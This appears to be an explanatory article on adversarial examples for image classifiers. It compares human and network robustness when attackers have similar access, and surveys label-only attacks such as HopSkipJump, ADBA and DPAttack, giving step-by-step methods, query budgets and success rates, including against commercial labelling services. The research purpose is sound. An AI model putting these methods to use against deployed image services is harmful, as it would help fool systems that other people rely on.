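# How robust neural networks appear when attackers get only human-level access

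## What an attacker can ask of a network and of a person

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. Current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and the network labels it "gibbon", while a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the picture and notes that the pattern changes each pixel value by less than 1/255 of the range from black to white. An ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small.

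Cases like the panda suggest that human vision is robust in some way that networks are not, which Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, describe as the general belief in their field. That belief may be correct, but some of the gap between people and networks could come from a difference in access. The attacker who altered the panda could read every weight in the network, and no attacker has had comparable access to a human viewer.

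### How to measure a small change

At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the panda photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, and researchers measure the size of δ in one of two ways:

L∞ norm: the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|

L2 norm: the overall length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²)

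The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a norm the experimenter picks. The choice of norm matters because L∞ and L2 can differ greatly on how much larger one change is than another. Turning one pixel from black to white has an L∞ size of 1, the maximum, and an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. Shifting all 150,528 values of a panda image by 1/255, which is invisible, has an L∞ size of about 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.52. The single-pixel change is therefore 255 times as large as the invisible one in L∞, but only about 1.14 times as large in L2.

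Such a small pattern works because its parts all push the score the same way. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights and can compute the gradient g, a list of 150,528 slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the network's score for "gibbon" rises as one pixel value rises. A small change δ raises the score by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker does best by shifting every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the score, for a gain of ε Σ|gᵢ|. If the attacker guesses the directions at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only about ε √(Σgᵢ²). When the slopes are all of equal size, the informed change is √150,528, or about 388, times as effective as the random one.

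Real networks are not linear, so the slopes change as the picture changes. The usual white-box attack, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step, and whenever the total change to the picture exceeds ε, it reduces the change to that limit.

### Standard and adversarial training

A standard classifier is a network trained on ordinary images only. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Adversarial training adds an attacker to the procedure. For each training image the program first looks for the change within ε that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image:

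standard training: minimise the average of loss(x, y)

adversarial training: minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

Here x is the image and y is its true label. The program adds the worst pattern it can find to the panda image before the network trains on it, and the network must still learn to label the image "panda".

Adversarial training helps a good deal but doesn't close the gap. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong adversarially trained classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The four are right on 71.0% to 79.7% of unaltered images. Their accuracy falls to between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong, mostly white-box attacks that researchers use to rank robust classifiers, at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Researchers also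 report such results as an attack success rate, the share of attacked images whose predicted label changes within the perturbation limit. Among images that each classifier originally got right, the rate is about 22% for the best of the four and 41% for the weakest. A person would presumably have trouble with very few of the same images.

Standard classifiers do much worse. Guo and colleagues measured the units just before the final decision in a standard ResNet-50, a widely used network. Small attacks changed a unit's response by more than ten times its ordinary variation across clean photographs.

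Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, often produce images that people mislabel too. The usual scores count these images as failures even when the attack has made them ambiguous to people as well, so the researchers conclude that networks are closer to human performance than the scores suggest. For larger photographs and perturbation limits like the one in the panda example, the apparent gap between networks and people remains.

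### The ladder of access

White-box access gives an attacker the most information about a network. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe several more restricted levels of access, with commercial image services in mind. At each successive level, the attacker learns less from submitting an altered image of a panda.

| Access | What comes back for one altered panda | What the attacker can do with it |
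|---|---|---|
| White-box | Anything the attacker cares to compute, including all 150,528 slopes | Follow the gradient directly |
| All scores | A probability for every class | Nudge the picture, see whether "gibbon" gains a fraction of a percent, and estimate the gradient from many nudges |
| Top scores | Probabilities for the leading classes only | Do the same, provided that "gibbon" stays among the leaders |
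| Hard label | The single word "panda" or "gibbon" | Learn which side of the decision boundary the picture is on |
| No queries | Nothing | Prepare the picture on another network and hope that it works |

The decision boundary in the fourth row is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another. In a hard-label query, the attacker submits one input and gets back only a class name, which doesn't show how near the input is to the boundary. The network returns "panda" both for a picture it almost classifies as a gibbon and for one it is nowhere near classifying that way. Label-only attacks get around this by querying inputs at the boundary, where a slight change can flip the label.

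Two quantities measure how well such an attack is going. The boundary distance is the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along the direction the attack has found, so a good attack makes it short. The gradient cosine is the cosine of the angle between the attacker's estimated direction and the true gradient. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and near 0 for a useless one. A random direction in the panda image's 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.003.

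The attacker on the bottom row relies on a surrogate model, a network they own and use in place of the target to compute gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and shows it to the target without doing any search on the target. This can work because different networks often make the same mistakes.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when the network returns less information. They attacked one ImageNet classifier at an L∞ limit of 0.05 and counted an attack as successful only if the network returned a wrong label chosen in advance. With all the probabilities available, the median attack took 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it took 49,624. With only the top label, it took 2.7 million, and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, and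 the task is easier if the attacker will accept any wrong label. Still, the increase is in the expected direction, and its size explains why attackers care about the query budget, the number of inputs they may submit per attacked image.

Money limits how many queries an attacker can send to a commercial service. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one such service, a million queries cost about $2,400. With a human viewer, the limit is endurance, since answering 2.7 million questions at one per second would take 31 days without sleep.

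### Where people stand on the ladder

An attacker who shows a person the altered panda learns only that the person says "panda". The attacker has no weights to download and no gradient to compute. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that attacks which need a model's architecture and parameters do not seem applicable to people without similar access to the brain. Researchers do show people images made to fool networks, but these are transfer attacks, which need the least access to the target. The apparent gap in robustness is therefore based on comparing networks under white-box attack with people under an attack that no one has fitted to them.

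The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological vision may have its own adversarial weaknesses, specific to each individual. Reznik and colleagues cite him and note that such weaknesses could stay hidden simply because it is hard to target one observer in an experiment.

Guo and colleagues came closest to a gradient attack on a primate visual system. They targeted a set of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. They recorded the neurons' responses with electrodes, fitted a network to them, computed attacks on that network, showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, and used the new responses to improve the fit. They repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, as the fitting data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples, the attacks at the smallest size became 2.7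 times as effective.

By the end, the neural sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units in the standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The figure for the neurons is a lower bound on their sensitivity, because the attacks on them were designed using an imperfect copy, while the networks faced white-box attacks. The experiment shows that small changes which seem harmless when chosen at random can have large effects on biological neurons when the attacker has something close to a gradient. It measured firing rates rather than an animal's judgement of what it is looking at, so it does not show that anyone can make a monkey or a person mistake a panda for a gibbon.

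### Performance, competence and fair comparison

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem with infants, whose behaviour can hide what they know. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they know things fall and keep dropping their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this lesson to machine vision. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, meaning the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is what the system does when tested. Limits on memory, on the senses or on the available answers can make performance fall short of competence, so two systems may behave differently for superficial reasons. Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for such limits before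 anyone infers a deep difference from behaviour.

One of his guidelines is to limit machines as humans are limited. He gives the example of Elsayed and colleagues, who put a model of the retina in front of their networks so that attacks had to work despite the blur of human vision. The attacks that worked also had some influence on people who saw the pictures briefly. Another guideline is to limit humans as machines are limited, for instance by making people choose from a network's fixed list of labels. Under that restriction, people shown noise patterns that a network labels "crossword puzzle" choose the same label more often than chance.

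The last guideline, which also applies to attacks, is to fit the task to the system under test, even if each system then gets different pictures. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. Each classifier matched human answers only at chance level on pictures aimed at it, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at other classifiers. People in such experiments are always in the easier position, because the pictures they see are aimed at networks.

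Firestone does not expect fair comparisons to remove every difference between networks and people, and he says that limits of this kind need not explain all human insensitivity to attacks. He gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same. People learn one such problem from six examples, but the best network tested was still not significantly above chance after a million. Limits on people cannot explain this difference, because people do better. When a difference remains after a fair test, it is stronger evidence that networks and people really differ.

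Firestone's retinal example limits what reaches the network but leaves the attacker with full access to the weights. He does not extend the guideline to the attacker, and there is a reasonable objection to doing so. A retina becomes part of the system under test, but hiding the weights changes nothing inside the network, so it cannot make the classifier more robust. The altered panda that the network labels "gibbon" is still exactly as close to the original. The narrower case for extending the guideline is that human robustness is known only against weak attackers, so the right comparison is a network's robustness against similar attackers.

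### Human-level access

Suppose an attacker shows a viewer altered images of pandas one at a time and asks whether each animal is a panda or a gibbon. The attacker faces four limits, which together make up human-level access. The attacker can make relatively few queries, because people get tired. Each reply is only a label. The answers are noisy, so the same image may get "panda" now and "gibbon" ten minutes later. The viewer also changes between queries, and may become stricter about what counts as a panda after seeing several hundred ambiguous images.

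The third and fourth limits need separate treatment. If answers are wrong at random, the attacker can repeat the question and take the majority answer. Repetition does not correct for drift, a change in the target itself, because later answers concern a different boundary from earlier ones.

A simple formula covers both. Let d be the distance by which a picture lies beyond the viewer's original decision boundary, on the gibbon side, and let b be the distance by which drift has since moved that boundary. Then

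P("gibbon") = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + e^(−s(d − b)))

The flip rate, λ, is the probability that an answer is wrong at random, however clear the image. The boundary slope, s, describes how sharply the probability of a label changes as an image crosses the boundary. When s is small, answers are uncertain over a wide range around the boundary. With λ at 10%, a picture exactly on the current boundary gets "gibbon" 50% of the time, and one at a distance of 1/s beyond it gets "gibbon" 68% of the time. Farther out, the probability approaches a maximum of 90%.

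The calculations use one profile: 1,000 trials with one label each, random flips at 10%, a blurred boundary and slow drift. These values are chosen, not measured, although the first two are realistic. In one experiment in Kul and Wills (2026), *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, each participant completed 1,200 trials, with rests between blocks. In another, 398 people labelled the same 270 pictures twice, seeing each for a twentieth of a second, and the median agreement between a person's two sets of answers, corrected for chance, was κ = 0.85. If the nine categories were equally common as answers, about 13% of answers changed, as they would with independent random flips at roughly 7%. Some of the changes must come from hard pictures rather than random slips, and a longer look would probably make people more consistent, so 10% is on the noisy side. The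 trial count is generous to the attacker in one respect, since Kul and Wills spread their 1,200 trials over 600 pictures and the profile uses all 1,000 on a single picture of a panda. The amount of blur and the speed of the drift are not based on comparable data and are assumptions to vary.

Even without noise or drift, 1,000 choices between two labels give an attacker at most 1,000 bits, since each choice carries at most one bit. By comparison, the gradient that a white-box attacker computes in one pass has 150,528 components.

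## Searching for an adversarial image with few labels

An attacker with few labels can use a rough estimate of the gradient, because a direction somewhat aligned with the gradient usually reaches the decision boundary much sooner than a random one. Since 2017, researchers have cut the number of labels needed from about a million to a few dozen, partly by finding better directions and partly by allowing larger changes to the image.

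### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an image that already has a different label, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph while keeping the label wrong. Most white-box attacks instead start from the original photograph and alter it until the label changes.

At each step the program makes a random sideways move, which keeps the image at the same distance from the panda photograph, and queries the network for a label. If the label is still wrong, the program moves the image slightly closer to the photograph and queries again. It keeps only the moves that leave the label wrong, so the image moves along the decision boundary and gradually approaches the photograph. The program also adjusts the length of its moves. Over a short distance the boundary is nearly flat,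 so about half of short sideways moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long and the program shortens them.

The final images were about as close to the originals as those from the best white-box attacks of the time. On a ResNet-50, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, or an L2 distance of about 0.12 over the whole image. The search took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations on the same network. An attacker who only wants the change to look small can stop much earlier. In one example, the search started from an image of a dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the network still classified the image as a dalmatian.

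The Boundary Attack is slow partly because it makes no use of failed moves. Each failure indicates a direction to avoid, but the program discards that information and draws another move at random.

### HopSkipJump, step by step

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the failed moves as well as the successful ones. Its method for an attacker who will accept any wrong label is as follows.

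1. **Find a starting image.** The attacker blends the panda photograph with random noise and raises the share of noise until the label changes.
2. **Search for the boundary.** The attacker queries the image halfway between the photograph and the starting image, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. With the precision that Chen and colleagues set for L2 attacks, this binary search takes about 26 queries.
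3. **Test small random changes.** The attacker adds 100 tiny random changes to the boundary image, one at a time, and records +1 for a wrong label and −1 for "panda".
4. **Average the changes.** The attacker multiplies each change by its +1 or −1 and takes the mean, which serves as an estimate of the gradient's direction.
5. **Take a step.** The attacker moves the boundary image in the estimated direction, further into the wrong-label region. If the label returns to "panda", the attacker halves the step until it is wrong again.
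6. **Repeat.** A new binary search, from the moved image back towards the photograph, usually meets the boundary at a closer point.

In symbols, the estimate in the fourth step is

estimated direction = (1/n) Σ φᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the i-th random change, scaled to a length of 1, and φᵢ is the answer to it. The boundary image always lies slightly on the wrong-label side, so a little more than half of the answers tend to be +1. Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer from each φᵢ to reduce the error this causes.

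The number of random changes grows each round, reaching 100√t in round t, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 10,000 for about 26. The table gives the median L2 distances that Chen and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The third column converts HopSkipJump's distances into the average change per pixel value, on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file.

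| Queries | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Average change per value | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.75 | 6.4/255 | 36.86 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 2.30 | 1.5/255 | 31.95 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.6/255 | 2.71 | 10.95 |

At 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's changes are about a quarter as long as the Boundary Attack's, but about 80 times as long as those Brendel and colleagues reached with 1.2 million queries. The two groups used different photographs and perhaps different copies of the network, so the second ratio is rough, but it is far too large for those differences to explain. The same kind of network looks much more robust when the attacker has to stop at 1,000 labels.

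### How much of the gradient the labels recover

A short calculation shows how good the estimate in the fourth step can be. Suppose the boundary is flat near the attacked image, so that a random change produces a wrong label exactly when it points to the gradient's side. Suppose also that the attacker scales the random changes, without affecting their direction, so that each of their d components has a typical size of 1.

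Multiplying a change by its answer makes its component along the gradient positive every time. The average size of that component is α = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other d − 1 components are positive or negative at random. When the attacker averages n changes, each of these components shrinks to a typical size of 1/√n, and together they have a length of about √((d − 1)/n). The estimate therefore has a length of α along the gradient and √((d − 1)/n) at right angles to it, so that

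expected gradient cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²))

with α² = 2/π, or about 0.64, for a sharp boundary and noiseless answers. (Noisy answers make α smaller.)

For an ImageNet input, d is 150,528. With 1,000 queries, nα² is about 637, and dividing 150,527 by 637 gives about 236. The cosine is then 1/√237, or 0.065. The table repeats the calculation for three budgets, with every query spent on a single estimate. Its last column assumes a flat boundary. If the nearest boundary point is a distance D from the photograph, the boundary is D/c away along a direction with cosine c.

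| Queries | Gradient cosine | Boundary distance, compared with the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 49 times |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 15 times |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 5 times |

Making ten times as many queries raises the cosine only about threefold. The attacker would need about a million labels to reach a cosine of 0.9.

The search is difficult because the image has so many dimensions. A random change to the panda image is almost entirely at right angles to the gradient, because 150,527 independent directions are at right angles to it and only one lies along it. Each label therefore adds a little information about the gradient and a lot of irrelevant pattern, which cancels slowly as more labels are combined. In an image with only 100 values, 1,000 labels would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.93.

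The flat-boundary calculation closely predicts the measured distance for a random direction, but not the distance after five rounds of HopSkipJump. If the nearest boundary point is about 0.12 away, as the Boundary Attack's results suggest, then a random direction, with its typical cosine of 0.0026, should reach the boundary at a distance of about 47. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 46.7 for random Gaussian noise on a ResNet-50, which is closer than one would expect from such a crude calculation. Five rounds of HopSkipJump should then reduce the distance to a little over 2, because the steps add up to a direction nearly as good as one estimated from all 1,000 labels, but the measured median is 9.75.

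The curvature of the decision boundary probably explains most of the difference. The first boundary image is mostly noise and lies far from the photograph, where the boundary may be oriented differently than it is near the panda. Even an accurate estimate of the gradient there would be a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example. HopSkipJump therefore spreads its queries over several rounds and re-estimates the gradient each time it gets closer to the photograph.

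### Searching among smooth patterns

An attacker can search fewer dimensions by trying only certain kinds of change. In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) search over grids of at most 18 × 18 cells with three colour values each, or 972 numbers, then enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

With 972 dimensions instead of 150,528, the gradient formula gives a cosine of 0.63 between the estimate from 1,000 labels and the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space. The attacker loses the rest of the gradient, so the estimate's cosine with the whole gradient is 0.63 multiplied by f, the length of the recoverable part as a share of the whole gradient's length. If the attacker picks the 972 dimensions at random, f is about √(972/150,528), or 0.08, and the overall cosine is 0.05. That is slightly worse than searching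 all the pixels, so reducing the number of dimensions doesn't help by itself.

The result changes if the smaller space holds more than its share of the gradient. Suppose it holds a tenth of the gradient's squared length. Then f is 0.32 and 1,000 labels give an overall cosine of 0.20, which would take 10,000 labels in the full space. But the restricted search's cosine can never exceed 0.32, so searching all the pixels works better beyond about 25,000 labels.

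Attackers therefore want to search a small space to which networks are unusually sensitive, and low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly across the picture, are a good choice. Liu and colleagues added noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs at one frequency at a time. Higher-frequency noise generally did less damage to the predictions of a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (which has a different design), and an adversarially trained network.

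Shukla and colleagues tested how the choice of search space affects an attack by running the same search on a ResNet-50 in two spaces with about the same number of dimensions. With 1,000 queries and an L2 limit of 20, the attack success rate was 66.7% using low-frequency patterns and 33.3% using random vectors. Restricting an older attack, Sign-OPT, to low frequencies also raised its success rate, from 43.5% to 56.0%, so the benefit is not limited to their own method.

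Smooth patterns leave out much of what a white-box attacker would use. Liu and colleagues found that in networks like ResNet-50, the signs of the largest 2% of the gradient's components change from one pixel to the next. The most damaging pattern for its size is fine-grained, and an attacker with few labels is very unlikely to find it. The attacker can quickly find a smooth pattern that works, though it has to be larger.

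### Attacks for small budgets

Shukla and colleagues designed their attack to use up to 1,000 queries, when other researchers usually allowed 10,000 or more. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where only a few trials are practical. The program fits a statistical model to the trials so far, then uses it to predict the likely result of an untried pattern and how uncertain that prediction is. It next tries the pattern with the most promising combination of the two.

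The attack tries changes that already respect the perturbation limit and stops at the first wrong label, rather than starting from a misclassified image or following the boundary. Until then, the network labels every attempt "panda", so the statistical model can't be used to distinguish attempts that nearly worked from those that were far off. The model mainly keeps the program from trying patterns too similar to earlier failures. The search is close to well-spaced guessing, and it works because a fair share of smooth patterns fool the network.

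With an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 1,000 queries, the attack changed the label of 67.5% of the images on a ResNet-50, 78.5% on VGG16 and 44.3% on Inception-v3, all standard classifiers trained on ImageNet. Successful attacks on the ResNet-50 took 46 queries on average. Most successes probably came within the first few dozen queries, and the remaining queries added few more.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), which introduces the approximation decision boundary approach, returns to following the boundary but uses simpler queries. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, r, so the attacker only has to choose whether each value goes up or down. The program starts with every value going up and r at its maximum of 1, which turns the panda photograph white. It then splits the list of values in half and makes two candidates, each reversing the direction of change for one half. Later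 rounds use smaller and smaller blocks.

RayS, an earlier attack with the same blocks, measures each candidate's boundary distance by binary search, which takes about 10 queries. Wang and colleagues realised that the attacker only needs to know which of two candidates is better. Their program tries both at the same r, and the comparison ends if one gives a wrong label and the other gives "panda". If both give a wrong label, the program tries a smaller r. If both then give "panda", it raises r part of the way back. When r is at the median of the likely boundary distances, each candidate has an even chance of success, so the two differ half the time. The program then needs two attempts on average, or four queries. In tests on six networks, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

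With up to 10,000 queries and an L∞ limit of 0.05, the better version of ADBA succeeded on at least 99.3% of images for each of the six standard classifiers. The median successful attack took between 115 and 273 queries, depending on the network. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the success rate was still about 90%.

Liu and colleagues aim at budgets below 100 queries. Their attack, DPAttack, saves queries by starting from a better pattern, built from the panda photograph. The program divides the photograph into small blocks and measures how strongly each frequency varies from block to block. It then draws a random pattern with the same mix of frequencies and keeps only the sign of each value. None of this takes any queries. On a ResNet-50, such patterns reach the decision boundary at a median L∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.339 for ADBA's starting direction. For a typical photograph,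 the attacker then needs only a small further reduction to get under a limit of 0.05.

DPAttack then improves the pattern by comparing candidates, much as ADBA does. ADBA's blocks can cut across regions where the starting pattern has a single sign, so DPAttack instead flips the signs of whole runs of equal signs. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 runs to decide on, depending on the block size, rather than 150,528 separate values.

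The table gives attack success rates on standard ResNet-50 classifiers at an L∞ limit of 0.05. A dash means the row has no figure for that budget.

| Attack | 10 queries | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, run by Liu and colleagues | 0% | 6% | 15% | 20.5% | 21% | – |
| HopSkipJump, run by Wang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | 12.7% |
| Bayesian optimisation, run by Shukla and colleagues | – | – | – | 67.5% | – | – |
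| ADBA, run by Wang and colleagues | – | – | – | about 90% | – | 99.3% |
| ADBA, run by Liu and colleagues | 0% | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | – |
| DPAttack, run by Liu and colleagues | 37% | 55% | 66% | 97.5% | 100% | – |

The results for ADBA are the most reliable, since two groups tested it on different images and got similar rates at 1,000 queries. DPAttack's figures come from its designers, who used 200 images per test, so the margin of error at 50 queries is about seven percentage points either way. DPAttack's lead over ADBA there is much larger than that. The 37% at 10 queries is for a version of DPAttack with a block size fixed in advance. The other DPAttack figures are for a version that chooses the block size for each image, which takes about 15 queries.

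HopSkipJump's low scores are harder to accept. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ distance of 0.057 at 1,000 queries and 0.017 at 5,000, so by their measurements the attack should succeed on well over half of the images at the larger budget. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it barely improved between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, which looks more like a stalled search than a shortage of labels. In L2, Shukla and colleagues also found that HopSkipJump got within a distance of 10 on only 14.8% of images at 1,000 queries, although its designers reported a median of 9.75. Differences in settings, images or network training could contribute. The newer attacks' margin over HopSkipJump is therefore probably exaggerated, though this doesn't affect their own success rates.

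The 50-query column matters most for the comparison with people, because a person could answer 50 questions about a panda in a few minutes. With that many labels, an attacker who may alter every pixel value by 0.05 can change a standard ResNet-50's answer on about half of the photographs. Allowing only a few dozen queries therefore gives a standard network little protection at this pixel limit, though adversarially trained classifiers resist the attack much better. The attacker needs so few answers because most of the useful information is in the starting pattern, which reflects what researchers have learned about networks in general.

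Larger networks are somewhat harder to fool. Liu and colleagues also attacked a CLIP model, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, on photographs of everyday objects. DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images with 50 queries and 78.5% with 1,000, compared with 7.5% and 61% for ADBA. Against four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack's success rates ranged from 75% to 100%, with an average of about 20 queries. Such services can have many near-synonyms among their labels, so some of these successes may be less serious than they sound.

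### Any wrong label or a chosen one

All the success rates in the table count any change of label as a success. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for dog breeds, and an attack that changes the label from one breed of terrier to another counts as much as one that changes it from "panda" to "gibbon". The original panda example had a specific wrong answer, as does an experiment that asks a viewer to choose between "panda" and "gibbon".

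Getting a network to give a chosen label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. To get a panda labelled as a gibbon, HopSkipJump starts from a photograph of a gibbon and moves it towards the panda. After 1,000 queries the median L2 distance is 71.99, an average change of 47/255 per pixel value, and much of the starting photograph may still be visible. Even after 20,000 queries, the distance is larger than it is after 1,000 queries when any wrong label will do. Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting photograph is partly responsible, because the search can get stuck in a poor region of the boundary.

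Shukla and colleagues made a classifier give 48.9% of images a chosen label within 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, at an L∞ limit of 0.1. These pictures have only 3,072 values and ten possible labels, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a full-size panda photograph. An attacker who needs a particular label can also use a surrogate model to choose search directions, as Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT do.

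### Whether people can see the changes

An L∞ limit of 0.05 allows each value to change by almost 13 steps on the 255-step scale. That is about 13 times the change in the panda example and more than three times the limit of 4/255 common in tests of robust classifiers. ADBA and DPAttack change every value by the same amount, so an image at the limit is at an L2 distance of about 19 from the original, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white.

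Changes within such limits can be visible, although Liu and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. Where a smooth pattern changes sign, neighbouring regions can differ by as much as 26 steps more than they did in the original. On a clear sky this would show as a faint mosaic or set of stripes, but fur or leaves could hide it. HopSkipJump's changes at 1,000 queries average about 6 steps and have a finer grain, like the noise in a photograph taken in poor light. By 5,000 queries the average is 1.5 steps, and few people would notice the changes.

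Success rates fall quickly when the attacker has to keep the change small. Shukla and colleagues tested three L2 limits at 1,000 queries:

| L2 limit | Average change per value, at most | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13/255 | 66.7% | 39.9% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 6.6/255 | 37.2% | 22.7% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 3.3/255 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 24.0% |

Even a limit of 5 is about 40 times the distance the Boundary Attack reached with its 1.2 million queries. With 1,000 labels, this attacker can usually fool a standard ResNet-50 using a pattern that a careful viewer might notice, but a much fainter pattern works only about one time in five. Someone who notices a faint mosaic over a panda will presumably still call it a panda.

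## Standard and adversarially trained classifiers under label-only attack

An attacker with 1,000 labels should do worse against an adversarially trained network than against a standard one, because adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the photographs. The size of the difference is hard to predict because researchers develop and rank robust classifiers mainly with attacks that use gradients. The same training might give more or less protection against an attacker who sees only labels.

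### RobustBlack

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, ran thirteen attacks on two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained. None of the attacks needs the target's weights. Following the rules of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, they used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, set an L∞ limit of 4/255, and counted any change of label as a success. They then attacked nine robust networks from the leaderboard, including the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

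Eleven of the thirteen attacks get much of their information from surrogate models. The other two, SignFlip and Square, use only the target's answers and make at most 1,000 queries per photograph.

SignFlip needs only labels. It starts from a change large enough to produce a wrong label, then alternates between shrinking the change slightly and reversing its direction for a small random set of values. It keeps a move only if the label is still wrong.

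The Square attack needs the network's scores. It picks a random square patch of the picture, shifts the pixel values in it up or down by the full ε, and keeps the change if doing so reduces the true label's lead over the highest-scoring other label.

The table gives attack success rates for seven of the robust networks at 4/255. The first three had ordinary adversarial training. The last four also had heavy data augmentation (training on many altered copies of each photograph), extensive pretraining and other refinements. Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers.

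| Network | Weights, in millions | SignFlip (labels) | Square (scores) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 4.60% | 20.58% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 4.29% | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 3.79% | 15.09% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 1.63% | 8.90% | 28.01% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 1.28% | 8.71% | 27.14% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 1.42% | 8.56% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 1.65% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

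With 1,000 labels, SignFlip changes the adversarially trained ResNet-50's answer on about 4.3% of photographs, while AutoAttack does so on more than 40%. On Swin-L, the rates are about 1.6% for SignFlip and 25% for AutoAttack. Square's access to scores explains part of the difference between its results and SignFlip's, but the two attacks also search differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the scores alone.

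At rates this low, some of the successes are probably photographs for which the network's top two labels were already nearly tied. Djilani and colleagues also tested a single fixed pattern, made on a surrogate model and added to every photograph without any queries. It changed the label of 1.02% of photographs on the ResNet-50 and 0.21% on Swin-L. Compared with this pattern, a thousand queries with SignFlip raise the success rate by only about three percentage points on the ResNet-50 and one and a half on Swin-L.

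An old suspicion about adversarial training is that it can make a network appear robust because its gradients are misleading, so that white-box attacks fail even though the decision boundary is close. According to Djilani and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues found this problem in 2017 in networks adversarially trained on very small changes. Label-only attacks could expose such a network because they don't use its gradients. If the networks in the table had this weakness, SignFlip and Square might be expected to beat AutoAttack, but they do far worse. This is only moderate evidence that the networks don't have the weakness, since 1,000 queries may be too few to reveal it.

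### The standard network at the same limit

Djilani and colleagues report less exact results for the standard ResNet-50. At 4/255, Square and every other attack except SignFlip and the fixed pattern succeeded on more than 40% of photographs.

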